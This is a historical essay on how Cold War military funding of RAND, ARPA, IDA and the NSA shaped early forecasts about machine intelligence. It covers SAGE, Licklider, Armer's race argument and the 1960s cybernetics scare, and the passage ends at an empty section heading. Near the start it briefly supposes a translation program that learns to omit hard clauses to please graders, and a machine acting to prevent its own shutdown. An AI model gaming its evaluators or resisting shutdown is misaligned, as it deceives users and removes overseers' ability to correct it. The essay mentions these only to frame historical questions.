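# How Defense-Funded Futurism Shaped the Questions Asked About Machine Intelligence

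## Who paid for forecasts of intelligent machines, and how a forecast frames a question

Defense-funded futurism is the organized forecasting of long-range technological and social change that military or intelligence agencies fund, or that institutes dependent on those agencies carry out. It began on a large scale in the United States at the end of the Second World War, a decade before artificial intelligence (AI) had a name. Officers wanted to know what weapons, computers and hostile powers would look like in ten to fifty years, and institutes such as the RAND Corporation in Santa Monica, California, hired mathematicians, engineers and social scientists to make forecasts. Some of these institutes and agencies later conducted or funded much of the early research on intelligent machines.

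People now argue about when machines will match humans at most intellectual work, whether the United States or China will get there first, and whether anyone could correct such machines if they went wrong. An air force in 1950 also asked when any new weapon would arrive and which rival might get it first. People today may have inherited these questions from those who paid for the early forecasts, or the similarity may be a coincidence.

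### The institutions and their payers

General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, expected wartime scientists to return to universities and industry after the war, and he wanted to keep some of them. American Heritage's *Scientists At War*, a popular history, describes his efforts. In November 1944 he asked his chief scientific adviser, Theodor von Kármán, to set aside the current war and study future ones. Von Kármán's board replied with *Toward New Horizons*, a multivolume report that urged the air staff to take continuous advice on scientific research. Arnold pledged ten million of the thirty million dollars left in his wartime research budget to the Douglas Aircraft Company to house a group of civilian planners.

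Hounshell (1997), in *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*, follows that group from its start. Project RAND (for "research and development") was at work inside Douglas by March 1946, under a contract that promised the Air Force "independent objective analyses." Douglas's managers soon worried that the apparent conflict of interest would hurt their bids for aircraft orders. In May 1948 RAND left the company and became a private nonprofit, the RAND Corporation, with the help of a large interest-free loan from the Ford Foundation. The Air Force remained its main source of money until 1962. In the first half of 1949 the missile, electronics and aircraft departments received 62 percent of the research budget, social science 11 percent and economics 6 percent. RAND was also one of the places where AI research began. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw developed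 a program there that proved theorems in logic, and by 1960 they had a successor, the General Problem Solver.

The armed services also paid scientists directly. Congress created the Office of Naval Research in August 1946 as the first permanent military agency for funding civilian science in peacetime, according to the office's *Records Overview for Researchers*. The law President Truman signed charged the office with fostering science because of its importance to "future naval power" and national security. Neil McElroy, the secretary of defense, set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) on February 7, 1958, in response to alarm over Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in October 1957. DARPA's *ARPA is born* lists the agency's first lines of work as space technology, ballistic missile defense and solid propellants. ARPA added an office for computing in the early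 1960s.

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) dates from 1956. It was a nonprofit overseen by a group of universities that included MIT and Stanford, and its published timeline includes a division responsible for technical support to ARPA. Hunter, in *Institute for Defense Analyses*, describes IDA's legal type, the federally funded research and development center. Washington created such centers after the war to keep its access to technical experts. The Defense Department paid both RAND and IDA through what officials called level-of-effort contracts. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, described these as yearly awards to the same nonprofit centers for a quantity of professional time, counted in man-months or man-years. A sponsor who buys time in this way leaves much of the choice of questions to the people doing the work.

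Herman Kahn, who had made his name at RAND with studies of how a country might survive nuclear war, organized the Hudson Institute in July 1961 at Croton-on-Hudson, New York. It later published *The Year 2000*, one of the best-known forecasts of the decade. A 1968 General Accounting Office review found that Hudson's contracts from its founding through fiscal year 1966 totaled $5.741 million, of which $587,000 came from outside government. The Office of Civil Defense, a branch of the Army, supplied $1.721 million. Other clients included ARPA and the Air Force, but also the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, so not all of the government money was defense money.

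The most quoted forecasts of automation came out as RAND "P" papers, a series for work that no sponsor had ordered, which complicates the question of who paid for them. *Early RAND* (Digby 2001), which gathers staff recollections, is a P paper, and the notice at its front describes Papers as their authors' personal work, published without formal review, rather than as results of sponsored research. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer 1964) appeared in the same series. It surveyed experts by the Delphi method, in which people answer repeated questionnaires and see a summary of the group's replies before each new round. Its title page carries a disclaimer on behalf of RAND and its government sponsors.

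The Air Force did not commission the study, but RAND still influenced it. Gordon and Helmer explained that RAND's work often touched on plans for the distant future, and that their picture of that future was bound to affect what they recommended. Two of their six topics were preventing war and future weapon systems. Of the 82 people who answered, 35 were RAND staff and 7 were RAND consultants.

### One machine, three questions

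Framing is the choice of what counts as the problem. It determines which questions a study asks and therefore which answers are possible. For example, RAND researchers worked on machine translation from Russian into English during the 1950s, and a study of such a machine could ask very different questions about it.

The answer to "When will a machine do this task?" is a capability forecast, an estimate of what machines will be able to do and by when. To make one, researchers poll experts, devise tests of translation quality and plot the scores over the years.

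*Will the enemy have it first?* Forecasters who ask this question gather intelligence on Soviet laboratories and compare budgets, and they often end up arguing for spending more, sooner. They consider defects in the machine mainly as causes of delay.

*Will it do what we meant?* If engineers tune a Russian-to-English translation program to please graders who read no Russian, it may come to produce smooth English that leaves out the clauses it cannot handle, and the graders will give it higher marks for this. Researchers study what the graders reward, how to check the output against the original, and how to notice omissions before somebody acts on the translation.

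A forecaster could name the exact month when an intelligent machine will arrive and still know nothing about what the question leaves out. A questionnaire that asks only for a year also gives experts no room to mention those omissions.

The smooth translator is an example of misalignment, in which a machine competently pursues a goal that its makers or users did not intend. A translator that garbles every tenth word is merely bad at its job. Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Misalignment need not lead to loss of control. A clerk can switch off a translator used in one office, but stopping it is harder if a whole government depends on it or if it can act to prevent its own shutdown. Misuse occurs when people use a working machine for bad ends, as when a secret police force runs every foreign letter through an excellent translator. These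 are present-day terms, and a forecaster in 1960 could have raised any of these worries in other words, so anyone searching the old studies has to look for the worries rather than the terms.

In a speech on November 13, 1957, a few weeks after Sputnik, President Eisenhower predicted discoveries more startling than nuclear fission. He then said, as quoted in DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise*, "The question is: Will we be the ones to make them?" A listener who accepts that question will look for more scientists and larger budgets. This framing leaves out whether people could manage the discoveries afterward. Professional forecasters understood that their work had such effects. In *Prospects of Technological Progress*, Helmer (1967) set out to focus less on the forecasts themselves than on how forecasting helps shape a society's future.

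RAND's analysts had encountered a problem similar to misalignment in their own work. Their first large systems analysis, led by Edwin Paxson, compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs to find the one that would do the most damage per dollar in a single strike on the Soviet Union. It recommended a huge fleet of cheap bombers of Second World War type, but ignored how little fissile material the United States had for bombs. Air Force pilots, who wanted a far more advanced aircraft, hated the result. Hounshell reports that people at RAND came to speak of a "specification problem", meaning the question of what exactly a calculation was optimizing and what it should optimize. The parallel with an intelligent machine is loose, because a calculation on paper does not act in the world. Still, the episode shows that by about 1950 people at RAND knew from experience that a powerful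 method can give a precise answer to the wrong question. If their forecasts of thinking machines left out that danger, it was probably not because they were unfamiliar with the general idea.

### A strong and a weak form of the claim

The strong version of the claim is that defense money determined which questions were asked. On this view, sponsors cared about dates and rivals, so forecasters wrote about those, and misaligned machines dropped out of the discussion because nobody with a budget had asked about them. The weak version is that defense money made some questions easier to ask and fund, while others stayed open to anyone who would pursue them unpaid or on another funder's grant.

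Hounshell describes a dispute between similar positions in the history of physics and engineering. Paul Forman argued in 1985 that military funding changed the content of quantum electronics research as well as the institutions that did it, and Stuart Leslie extended the argument to MIT and Stanford. Roger Geiger and Daniel Kevles replied that Leslie had shown that research grew rapidly, but not that it departed from a "natural" path. In their view, the money generously supplemented research that was already heading the same way. Forecasting raises the same difficulty, since nobody can observe what American futurists would have asked without the Cold War. The weak form, by contrast, is almost too safe, because any patron makes something easier. It is informative only if it specifies how many questions of each kind there were and how much money supported them.

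The institutions' behavior is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that sponsors firmly controlled the questions. In 1962 Eugene Zuckert, the secretary of the Air Force, tried to rein RAND in, under pressure from Congress to cut back on consultants. RAND's president, Frank Collbohm, told him he could either give RAND what it wanted or close it down, and the Air Force gave way. RAND economists told the Air Force that military research suffered from too much central planning, and one of them made the same argument in *Fortune*. At Hudson, auditors found contracts so broad that they allowed "a great deal of leeway," and the Office of Civil Defense judged seven of eleven reports less useful than it had hoped or in need of major revision.

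Ed Barlow's recollection in Digby's collection closely fits the weak form. Barlow, who came to RAND in 1948, remembered that researchers were free to pick their topics and reach conclusions Collbohm disliked. In 1960 he told Collbohm that he was tired of Air Force problems and wanted to work on other, perhaps more constructive, things. Collbohm said he could, but there would be no money to pay him. The Hudson Institute's *History & Values* gives a similar account of a whole organization, which began to examine domestic, social and economic issues as funding for military projects fell. Hounshell goes further, concluding that the Cold War setting led RAND's researchers to assumptions that structured the problems they chose.

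Hounshell cites James Fleck's finding that military sources supplied 75 percent of AI funding between 1954 and 1964, and that they could skirt the usual peer review and build up a few favored centers. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports that the federal government provided the vast majority of university research funds in computing. It also lists civilian agencies among AI's backers, including the National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation and NASA. Private civilian money paid for the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College that fixed the name "artificial intelligence", which ran on a Rockefeller Foundation grant. All of this funding went to building intelligent machines, though, and forecasts sometimes had different funders.

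The most direct evidence for deciding between the two forms would be the printed question in a questionnaire, contract or call for proposals. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) uses this kind of evidence for a recent period, examining the Defense Department's grant solicitations to AI researchers from 2007 to 2023. For older forecasts, one can count the items about dates, rivals, misuse and misalignment. A category with no items is most informative when other writers of the same years had already raised the subject and the forecasters could have known about it.

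Budgets are harder to interpret. A program that follows a forecast may have been influenced by it, but officials also commission forecasts to justify programs they have already chosen, so the sequence of events matters as much as the amounts of money.

The movement of people and methods is easier to document. RAND staff went to NASA, to ARPA and, under Robert McNamara in the 1960s, to senior posts in the Pentagon. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a paper from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, traces much of the early impetus of futures research to mid-1960s studies at RAND and the aerospace firm TRW, which many other organizations then imitated. Organizations that borrow a method need not share its first users' worries, since they can ask a Delphi panel about shutdown failures as readily as about missiles.

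The most telling comparison is with people who had no defense money. *The Future of the World* (Andersson 2018) describes futurology as a struggle between those who wanted to manage the Cold War world and those who wanted to transform it. The journalist Robert Jungk, the urban theorist Lewis Mumford and the Quaker couple Elise and Kenneth Boulding were deeply troubled by the use of prediction as a Cold War instrument and treated the future as a moral matter. But the two camps had some contact. Gordon and Helmer thanked Bertrand de Jouvenel, the French thinker behind the Ford Foundation-supported Futuribles project, for responding to their survey. If the dissenters were also silent about misaligned machines, defense money is a poor explanation for the silence at RAND. The computers of the time may have been too weak for most people to worry about their goals.

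## 1945 to 1963: air defense and the division of work between people and machines

In 1945 Army Air Forces planners began with human weaknesses, which they could measure. In the summary volume of *Toward New Horizons*, reprinted in *Prophecy Fulfilled* (Gorn 1994), Theodore von Kármán calculated how far an airplane travels before its pilot can respond. At 600 miles per hour it covers 880 feet per second. A pilot needs about 0.2 seconds for a simple reaction, so the airplane flies 176 feet before he responds, and at least twice as far if he has to choose between responses. Von Kármán called human reaction time "unalterable" and expected airplanes to keep getting faster.

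His remedy was to make the equipment more automatic, one task at a time. Experimental radar-controlled guns could already lock on to an aircraft and track it. If engineers could make such devices light enough, he wrote, the man on board would contribute only "the will to fight", which nobody had yet built into a machine. He looked forward to a "war machine in the proper sense of the word", consisting only of technical devices, with a master strategist and his staff directing every detail. He expected pilotless aircraft to take over some missions but never replace manned ones completely. In his memoirs, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Toward New Horizons*, Arnold recalled asking the scientists to think about airplanes that could fly without a crew.

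Von Kármán considered a machine that strikes the wrong thing. A missile that steers toward gamma rays would ignore radio transmitters and head for unshielded atomic power plants, so to some extent it could recognize its target automatically, but an enemy could build a decoy. This is close to the problem of the translator that learned to please its graders, because the missile follows a signal its makers chose as a stand-in for what they cared about. Von Kármán mentioned only the case where an enemy exploits this weakness deliberately.

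He also expected reliability to become an urgent problem as instruments took over more jobs, and he suggested a special staff trained in both engineering and psychology to fit the equipment to its operators. RAND had at least part of the forecast, since a copy of the companion volume on guided missiles and pilotless aircraft, by Dryden, Pickering and colleagues (1946), has a Project RAND stamp.

### SAGE and its operators

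After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, George Valley, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), called von Kármán, by then chairman of the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board, about Soviet bombers. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which grew out of Valley's campaign, he visited a radar station and found equipment left over from the Second World War and operators with minimal instruction in air defense. The Air Force gave him a committee of eight scientists, which began meeting weekly in January 1950.

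The committee concluded that the country needed many radars close together, because a low-flying bomber stays below a distant radar's horizon and a Soviet crew would need to fly low for only about a tenth of the journey. Something had to combine the radars' reports in one place and work out where to send the interceptors while the bombers were still in the air. Valley wanted a computer for this, but several manufacturers he called dismissed him as a crackpot because they could not conceive of a computer that kept up with events as they happened.

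MIT was building a digital computer, Jay Forrester's Whirlwind. It had begun as part of a flight simulator for the Office of Naval Research, which was about to abandon it. In September 1950 a radar at Hanscom Field, outside Boston, tracked a passing aircraft and sent the signal by telephone line to Whirlwind, which displayed the result on its monitor. The next year a study group of 28 scientists endorsed a central digital computer, and the plan became the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE. According to MITRE's *The SAGE Story*, the system eventually included hundreds of radars and 24 direction centers, and it cost more than the Manhattan Project. Three of its designers, Everett, Zraket and Bennington, called it "a data processing system for air defense" in their paper *Sage*.

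People did much of the processing. According to a *SAGE Talk Transcript*, the computer in each direction center calculated the paths of the aircraft in its sector and displayed them as tracks on consoles. Tracking operators watched the traffic and passed any unidentified track to colleagues in another section, who identified it. Operators could also request information about an aircraft and use a light gun to assign it an identification number on the screen, as the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* explains. Officers made the decisions about interception.

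Engineers building an air defense system like SAGE had to decide, for each console, which judgments they could program before the center opened and which they had to leave to an airman. The question of which tasks to give to machines, and when, therefore came with a budget and a deadline. By the time SAGE became fully operational in 1963, missiles had replaced bombers as the main threat.

### What people do better, and what machines do better

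The psychologist Paul Fitts asked the same question in general terms in 1951. He had studied pilots and cockpits for the Army Air Forces, and he edited a report on air navigation and traffic control for the National Research Council. In it, he and his coauthors listed what people did better than the machines of the day and what the machines did better.

| People did better at | Machines did better at |
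|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals |
| Perceiving patterns in light or sound | Applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Storing much information for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Reasoning inductively, from cases to rules | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
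| Exercising judgment | Doing many different things at once |

Fitts limited his comparison to "present-day machines". Tasks he listed as better done by people might move to the machines' list as engineers improved the machines, and forecasters could try to predict when. *Designing an Artificial Student* (Hormann, 1964) describes the usual practice of giving routine work to the computer and higher-level thinking to the person as a "so-called 'natural' division", and identifies the attempt to change that division as a major concern of AI research.

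Comparing the skills of people and machines does not settle which should be able to overrule the other. If an engineer gives every task to whichever side performs it better, people may be left only to supervise, which they do badly. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, showed in 1948 that people who watch a display for rare signals start to miss more of them within half an hour. Researchers who studied operators therefore had good reason to worry that people would lose control of automatic equipment. They wrote mostly about attention, workload and the layout of controls, and they took the machine's purpose as given.

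### From radar crews to the General Problem Solver

RAND studied the people at the consoles. In 1952 its Systems Research Laboratory built a mock-up of an Air Force direction center in Santa Monica, where crews tracked imaginary aircraft while researchers recorded what they said and did. Allen Newell, who worked on the experiments, needed a steady supply of realistic radar pictures. To make them, he and J. C. Shaw, a RAND programmer, used a punched-card calculator to print maps with symbols for airplanes.

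Herbert Simon, who taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, began consulting for the laboratory that year and later recalled how much the maps had impressed him. A machine built for arithmetic was handling symbols that stood for places and things, so it might handle symbols of any kind. The crews' work suggested that people processed information in a similar way, since an operator took in information, applied some rule to it and passed on the result. Newell and Simon came to think they could describe a person solving a problem in the same terms as a running program. *Will the Computer Outwit Man?* (Burck, 1964), a long article in *Fortune*, reported this as the working assumption of the whole field.

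Newell, Simon and Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist in 1955 and 1956. The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. Their General Problem Solver handled a wider range of problems. It compared its current position with the goal, picked out a difference between them and looked for a step that would reduce it. If something blocked that step, removing the obstacle became a subgoal.

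In his 1964 talk *Time Is*, Howard Campaigne gave an example of how much a subgoal can shorten a search. A blind search for six unknowns with forty possible values each has to cover about four billion combinations. If a subgoal lets the program settle three unknowns first and then the other three, it needs only two searches of 64,000 combinations each, which cuts the work by a factor of 32,000.

A person supplied each theorem or puzzle. The program could choose a useless subgoal, but in a logic exercise this wasted only machine time, so its builders had little practical reason to think about machines with bad goals. Some observers assumed the problem could not arise. Burck, for example, reasoned that if a computer ever surpassed human brainpower, broadly defined, its judgments would be superior too. His reasoning assumes that sound aims come with intelligence.

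The Air Force got the better radar crews it had paid for. The training program that came out of the experiments grew into the System Development Corporation, which wrote the programs for SAGE and later employed Hormann. Newell and Simon also arrived at a theory of thinking, which the Air Force had not requested. They did so because they had worked with crews, symbols and a calculator on an Air Force problem, and because RAND let them pursue something else.

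In a November 1957 speech to operations researchers, published the next year under his and Newell's names, Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics valued. He also predicted that by then most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about programs.

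None of this happened by 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, and later systems have proved far harder theorems. Psychologists used computer models widely, but most of their theories never became programs. The predictions were all about what machines would be able to do, but Simon ended the speech by saying that people would have to consider their role in a world where machines outstripped them in intellectual power and speed.

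### Licklider's twenty years

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) used a forecast with a date attached to justify a program of work. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist, had taken part in the 1951 study behind SAGE and then advised Lincoln Laboratory. He was not satisfied with semi-automatic systems. He wrote that their designers had set out to automate everything, fallen short, and left the operators with the tasks that had proved infeasible to automate. He wanted people and computers to solve problems together, in conversation.

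Licklider began by conceding to AI enthusiasts that machines might well outdo the human brain at most of its functions eventually, so what mattered was the length of the interim. He relied on "a multidisciplinary study group" that had examined the Air Force's future research problems and estimated that it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking or problem solving "of military significance." Writing in 1960, he had twenty years to work with, and he allowed five to develop the partnership between people and computers and fifteen to use it. He added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500", but that those years should be intellectually the most creative in history, so his case for starting work did not depend much on the date.

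Licklider did not name the study group or cite a report. The best candidate may be the summer studies of 1957 and 1958 at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, which von Kármán led and the National Academy of Sciences organized for the Air Force. They fit the description and the timing, but the identification is an inference. If it is right, the estimate came from the same series of Air Force forecasts as *Toward New Horizons*. The words "of military significance" show that the group was estimating when machines would become useful to the Air Force, which need not be the same as when they would become intelligent.

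Licklider supported his claim that people needed a computer partner with a record of his own working hours in 1957. About 85 percent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. He once spent several hours converting six sets of measurements into comparable form, and then needed only a few seconds to see what they meant. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate. He argued for urgency with a military example, in which a commander who has to formulate a problem today, see a programmer tomorrow and wait until next week for 47 seconds of calculation gets his answer after the battle is over.

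Licklider divided the work much as Fitts had. People would form hypotheses, judge results and handle the very rare events that no programmer had provided for. Computers would search, calculate, plot and simulate. People would also set the goals, "at least in the early years," but Licklider did not discuss who would set them after that.

The argument soon became part of decisions about research funding. In June 1961 the Pentagon gave ARPA the job of improving command and control, the means by which commanders follow events and direct their forces. ARPA asked IDA for a study. IDA reported in November that officials commonly overrated what computers could do and that a command's own staff would have to keep doing most of its information processing. It recommended research on topics including pattern perception, problem solving and learning. In 1962 ARPA made Licklider the first director of its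 Information Processing Techniques Office.

The IDA report contained nothing about time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once as if each had it to himself. Licklider had put it first among the requirements for symbiosis, since a large computer was too fast and too expensive to wait for one person to think. Eight of the first nine organizations his office funded in 1963 did work related to time-sharing. That April he wrote to the researchers about linking their computers in a network, an idea he had sketched three years earlier as a network of "thinking centers". He assured them that the military needed solutions to most of the problems they would meet on the way. Licklider had published his plan before the money arrived, and the study that ARPA commissioned lacked its most distinctive element, time-sharing. This is good evidence that his own ideas changed what ARPA paid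 for.

### A matter of self-respect

Intelligence officials were also interested in thinking machines. Campaigne headed research at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and deciphers foreign communications, from 1957 until he retired in 1970, according to NSA's *Growing Up with Computers*. In 1962, in *Aristocrat*, he tested how well a computer could solve simple substitution ciphers, in which each letter stands for another. NSA's machines had carried some problems almost all the way from intercepted message to plain text, but solving these simple ciphers proved surprisingly hard to mechanize.

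*Time Is*, a talk given to a military electronics conference on September 16, 1964, and printed in NSA's technical journal the following winter, argued that if anyone could build a thinking machine, then someone must, because "it is a matter of self-respect." It compared the project to climbing Everest and putting a man on the Moon. It cited no military requirement or Soviet deadline, though the audience would probably have accepted either.

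Much of the talk was about how to tell whether a machine is intelligent and what its builders would need. Campaigne asked for speed but showed that speed alone would not be enough. Even if only a millionth of the possible positions in chess mattered, a computer checking a million a second would take about 3 × 10^100 years to finish. He called the prediction that a machine would soon be chess champion "fatuous", arguing that a cyclist would win the Olympic footraces if the rules allowed bicycles.

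He came closest to discussing control when he wrote about learning. He saw no reason to assume a limit on how much a machine could learn, and he cited the British mathematician I. J. Good for the idea that a machine without such a limit would be the last invention people ever had to make. He then moved to another topic. He also worried that people and machines would fail to understand each other, and he opened with the legend of Roger Bacon's talking brass head, which smashed itself after Bacon's assistant wasted its time. He proposed better input and output equipment as the remedy.

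### Edwards's thesis and the freedom of ARPA's managers

The historian Paul Edwards made the fullest case that the Cold War shaped computing and AI in *The Closed World* (1996). By a closed world he meant a picture of the globe as a single system, in which every event was part of the contest with the Soviet Union and commanders could watch and control everything by computer. SAGE was his leading example. Over the same years, psychologists and AI researchers came to describe the mind as an information processor, which made it easier to imagine people as components of such a system. Edwards described a "mutual orientation" between scientists and the military, not generals dictating the science. Forrester's group turned to military problems to keep its support, and in turn taught the Air Force to want central digital control.

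The history of Whirlwind supports him. The Navy was about to drop the machine, and manufacturers thought Valley's idea was absurd. Without the Air Force's fear of bombers, computers that respond to events as they happen would probably have come later. The objection that defense money only enlarged research already heading the same way is weak here.

The influence of defense funding is harder to trace in AI itself. Arthur Norberg and Judy O'Neill, in *Transforming Computer Technology* (1996), describe a very small office at ARPA whose directors picked capable people, gave them large multiyear grants, and seldom told them what to work on. In 1963 the office, under Licklider, granted about $2 million to MIT's Project MAC, which included Marvin Minsky's AI group. Researchers there wrote programs that played chess and did algebra, which had no obvious use to a military commander.

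The managers had more freedom than some of the people they funded. Douglas Engelbart of the Stanford Research Institute, who later invented the computer mouse, proposed building an interactive workstation around a computer of his own. Licklider asked him instead to connect a display to a shared machine at the System Development Corporation in Santa Monica, and Engelbart remembered the first year as very unproductive for his purposes. The Pentagon had not asked for this change, which served Licklider's plan for time-sharing.

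With this much latitude, AI researchers could have studied how a machine might pursue the wrong goal. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, was warning about this problem in print, but hardly any of them took it up. In 1965 RAND itself published an attack on AI by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, which leading researchers brushed aside. A reviewer in NSA's *Cryptolog 11* later insisted that no thinking person should dismiss Dreyfus's 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*, which disputed how many human tasks a machine could ever take over.

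## 1959 to 1966: the fear of falling behind the Soviet Union

Like Dreyfus, many scientists and journalists in 1960 doubted that a machine could ever think, and AI researchers put much effort into answering them. Paul Armer, of RAND's Computer Sciences Department, answered them partly by pointing to the Soviet Union, where he had toured computing institutes in 1959 as one of eight American delegates. His paper *Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines* may contain the first race argument about AI, that is, an argument that a country must develop a technology quickly because a rival will otherwise have it first.

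Armer published his paper as one of RAND's unsponsored P papers. JF Ptak Science Books (2011) reproduces a bibliography that dates it to September 30, 1960, and lists a March 1963 reprint in the trade magazine *Datamation*. The bibliography comes from *Time Is*, a talk by Campaigne, the head of research at the NSA. Campaigne therefore knew of Armer's paper, but he still gave self-respect as the reason to build a thinking machine.

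### Armer's argument

Armer wanted a better climate for research on intelligent machines. He thought the usual question, whether a machine can think, got in the way because it allows only a yes or a no. He proposed treating intelligence as a continuum with many dimensions. A computer of 1960 could far surpass any person at arithmetic yet be much worse than a small child at recognizing a face. People can credit a machine with some intelligence without showing that it equals a brain, just as they agree that an airplane flies even though it doesn't match a bird in every respect. Only research could show how far engineers could move machines along the continuum.

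Armer then replied to the skeptics. Some compared machines with the greatest mathematicians and composers and judged them inadequate, but most people would fail the same comparison. Others defined thinking as something only people do, so no experiment could prove them wrong.

A continuum like Armer's measures a machine's ability but leaves out its goals. Armer was answering skeptics who denied that machines would ever be able to do much, so defense money need not explain the omission.

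He then compared attitudes in the two countries. He reported that Soviet scientists took intelligent machines seriously, but admitted that he knew little else. He had arrived in 1959 already convinced that the Soviet Union was making a large effort, but he saw no substantive results there. He could not get into the laboratory of L. I. Gutenmakher, who had written boldly about imitating the brain with electrical devices. Armer nevertheless concluded that the United States was in a technological race with the Soviet Union and that it was therefore important to act.

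His evidence does not support a claim that strong. Conviction may lead to a large program, but it is a poor measure of progress. The closed laboratory is even weaker evidence, because it would have looked the same from outside whether it contained a breakthrough or nothing of interest.

### RAND's watch on Soviet computing

The next summer, Edward Feigenbaum, a RAND consultant who had studied under Simon, traveled from a congress on automatic control in Moscow to five other Soviet cities. In *Soviet cybernetics and computer sciences, 1960*, his report to the Air Force, Feigenbaum (1961) concluded that Soviet computer research lagged behind the West, though not by a large margin, and would advance quickly if Soviet researchers got priority in using computers.

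Feigenbaum managed to interview Gutenmakher, in German. He asked how many people worked in the laboratory. "Enough," Gutenmakher replied, and when pressed for an order of magnitude he said, "Large." He said that some of them were working on a machine for geometry and that he employed no psychologists. When Feigenbaum told him of Newell and Simon's forecast that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, Gutenmakher called it too conservative. He had revealed little about his own work to support that view, though an American reader could take it as a sign of Soviet confidence.

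During the trip, guards at a leading Moscow computer institute turned visitors away, even some who had written invitations from its director. Feigenbaum supposed that officials could not keep track of several hundred foreign scientists and had simply closed every institute that was not on the official tour.

Outside Moscow, Feigenbaum found people short of computers. Staff at the computing center in Tbilisi, Georgia, asked him about the American chess program, who allowed him to do such research, and who paid for it. In Riga, E. I. Arin had written a program in the mid-1950s that learned to solve simple algebraic equations. He was now waiting for the only large computer in Latvia and doubted he would get much time on it for research. Publications had advertised Kiev as a center of "economic cybernetics," meaning the planning of an economy by computer. V. M. Glushkov, who directed the computing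 center there, told Feigenbaum that it had no such work under way, though he hoped to start some. Feigenbaum still thought efficient central planning by computer might be feasible fairly soon and would matter enormously to the Soviet economy.

*Soviet Cybernetics Technology* (Ware and Holland, 1963) traced RAND's growing interest in Soviet cybernetics to Armer's 1959 trip, which Willis Ware had also made. In late 1961 RAND began a series of translations and analyses of Soviet computing, paid for under its Air Force contract. The editors warned that Soviet articles about the same computer often contradicted each other, and that relying on any one of them could be "treacherous." *Cybernetics and its development in the Soviet Union* (Levien and Maron, 1964) was a survey for researchers, officials and the military. RAND was still publishing a *Soviet Cybernetics Review* in 1974.

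One documented effect of the concern about Soviet progress is that the Air Force paid for more than a decade of reading about Soviet computers. RAND's reports from this work both fed and corrected the argument that the two countries were in a race.

### The cybernetics scare

In 1948, Norbert Wiener gave the name cybernetics to the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Soviet writers at first attacked it as a capitalist pseudo-science. According to Kurek's *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet Union*, the Lenin State Library withdrew Wiener's book after a journalist, relying on an article in *Time*, denounced the subject. After Stalin died in 1953, Soviet scientists rehabilitated the field and expanded it to cover almost any use of mathematics or computers. In October 1961, the Communist Party adopted a program that gave cybernetics a leading part in building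 communism.

The historian Slava Gerovitch describes Washington's reaction in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009). The CIA set up a special branch to study Soviet cybernetics. Its analysts warned that computer-run factories might let the Soviet Union disrupt world markets, and senior staff wrote in August 1961 that the Soviets were ready to apply cybernetic control to society as a whole. According to Gerovitch, the analysts apparently mistook Soviet scientists' enthusiasm for government policy.

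On October 15, 1962, John J. Ford, who led the CIA's work on Soviet cybernetics, spoke to Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other officials at the home of Robert McNamara. News of Soviet missiles in Cuba cut the talk short. Two days later Ford sent a summary to Arthur Schlesinger Jr., a special assistant to the president. He wrote as a private citizen because the CIA had taken no official position. He warned that the Communist countries had a program to win the East-West conflict through cybernetics, and that the United States had neither a program nor a philosophy for it.

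In a memo to Robert Kennedy on October 20, during the missile crisis, Schlesinger warned that by 1970 the Soviet Union might have whole complexes of industries "managed by closed-loop, feedback control employing self-teaching computers." These computers would measure the results of their instructions and adjust the next ones. If Americans went on neglecting cybernetics, he concluded, "we are finished." The memo combined a forecast of Soviet capability by a specific date with an argument that the United States was in a race. Schlesinger assumed that the machines would work and would serve their owners.

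In November President Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, for a panel to "take a look at what we're doing compared to what they're doing." Wiesner, who had run MIT's electrical engineering department and regarded Wiener as his mentor, thought the idea of a cybernetics gap was "ridiculous in the extreme." His panel included Ware, from RAND, and the economist Kenneth Arrow. It met several times in 1963 before Kennedy's assassination and Wiesner's departure ended it.

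Arrow thought that Soviet mathematical planning was no more than the operations research American corporations were already doing, and that nobody had worked out how to use the mass of economic data the Soviets were collecting. Herbert Simon, who also took part, later recalled that the panel could have won AI research all the money it could use by declaring the Soviet project dangerous, but that it was "too honest" and reported that the CIA's document was "a fairy story."

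The panel's verdict is strong evidence that people funded by defense money did not always tell their sponsors what would bring in more of it. Simon stood to gain more than almost anyone from a finding of a cybernetics gap. But the panel accepted the president's framing and compared the two countries' efforts without asking whether either was safe.

The scare is also hard to connect to the growth of AI funding. ARPA began spending heavily on AI in 1963, and Gerovitch remarks on the timing. But ARPA had already taken on command and control and hired Licklider before Kennedy asked for a panel. Licklider was close to Wiesner and chaired a panel for his office, so the two efforts shared people, though nobody has produced a document showing that the scare led to money for AI. The scare may have reduced support for cybernetics itself, because the subject now sounded communist. Heinz von Foerster,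 a leading American practitioner, recalled that officials wanted to get rid of it as fast as they could.

### The CIA compares two research programs

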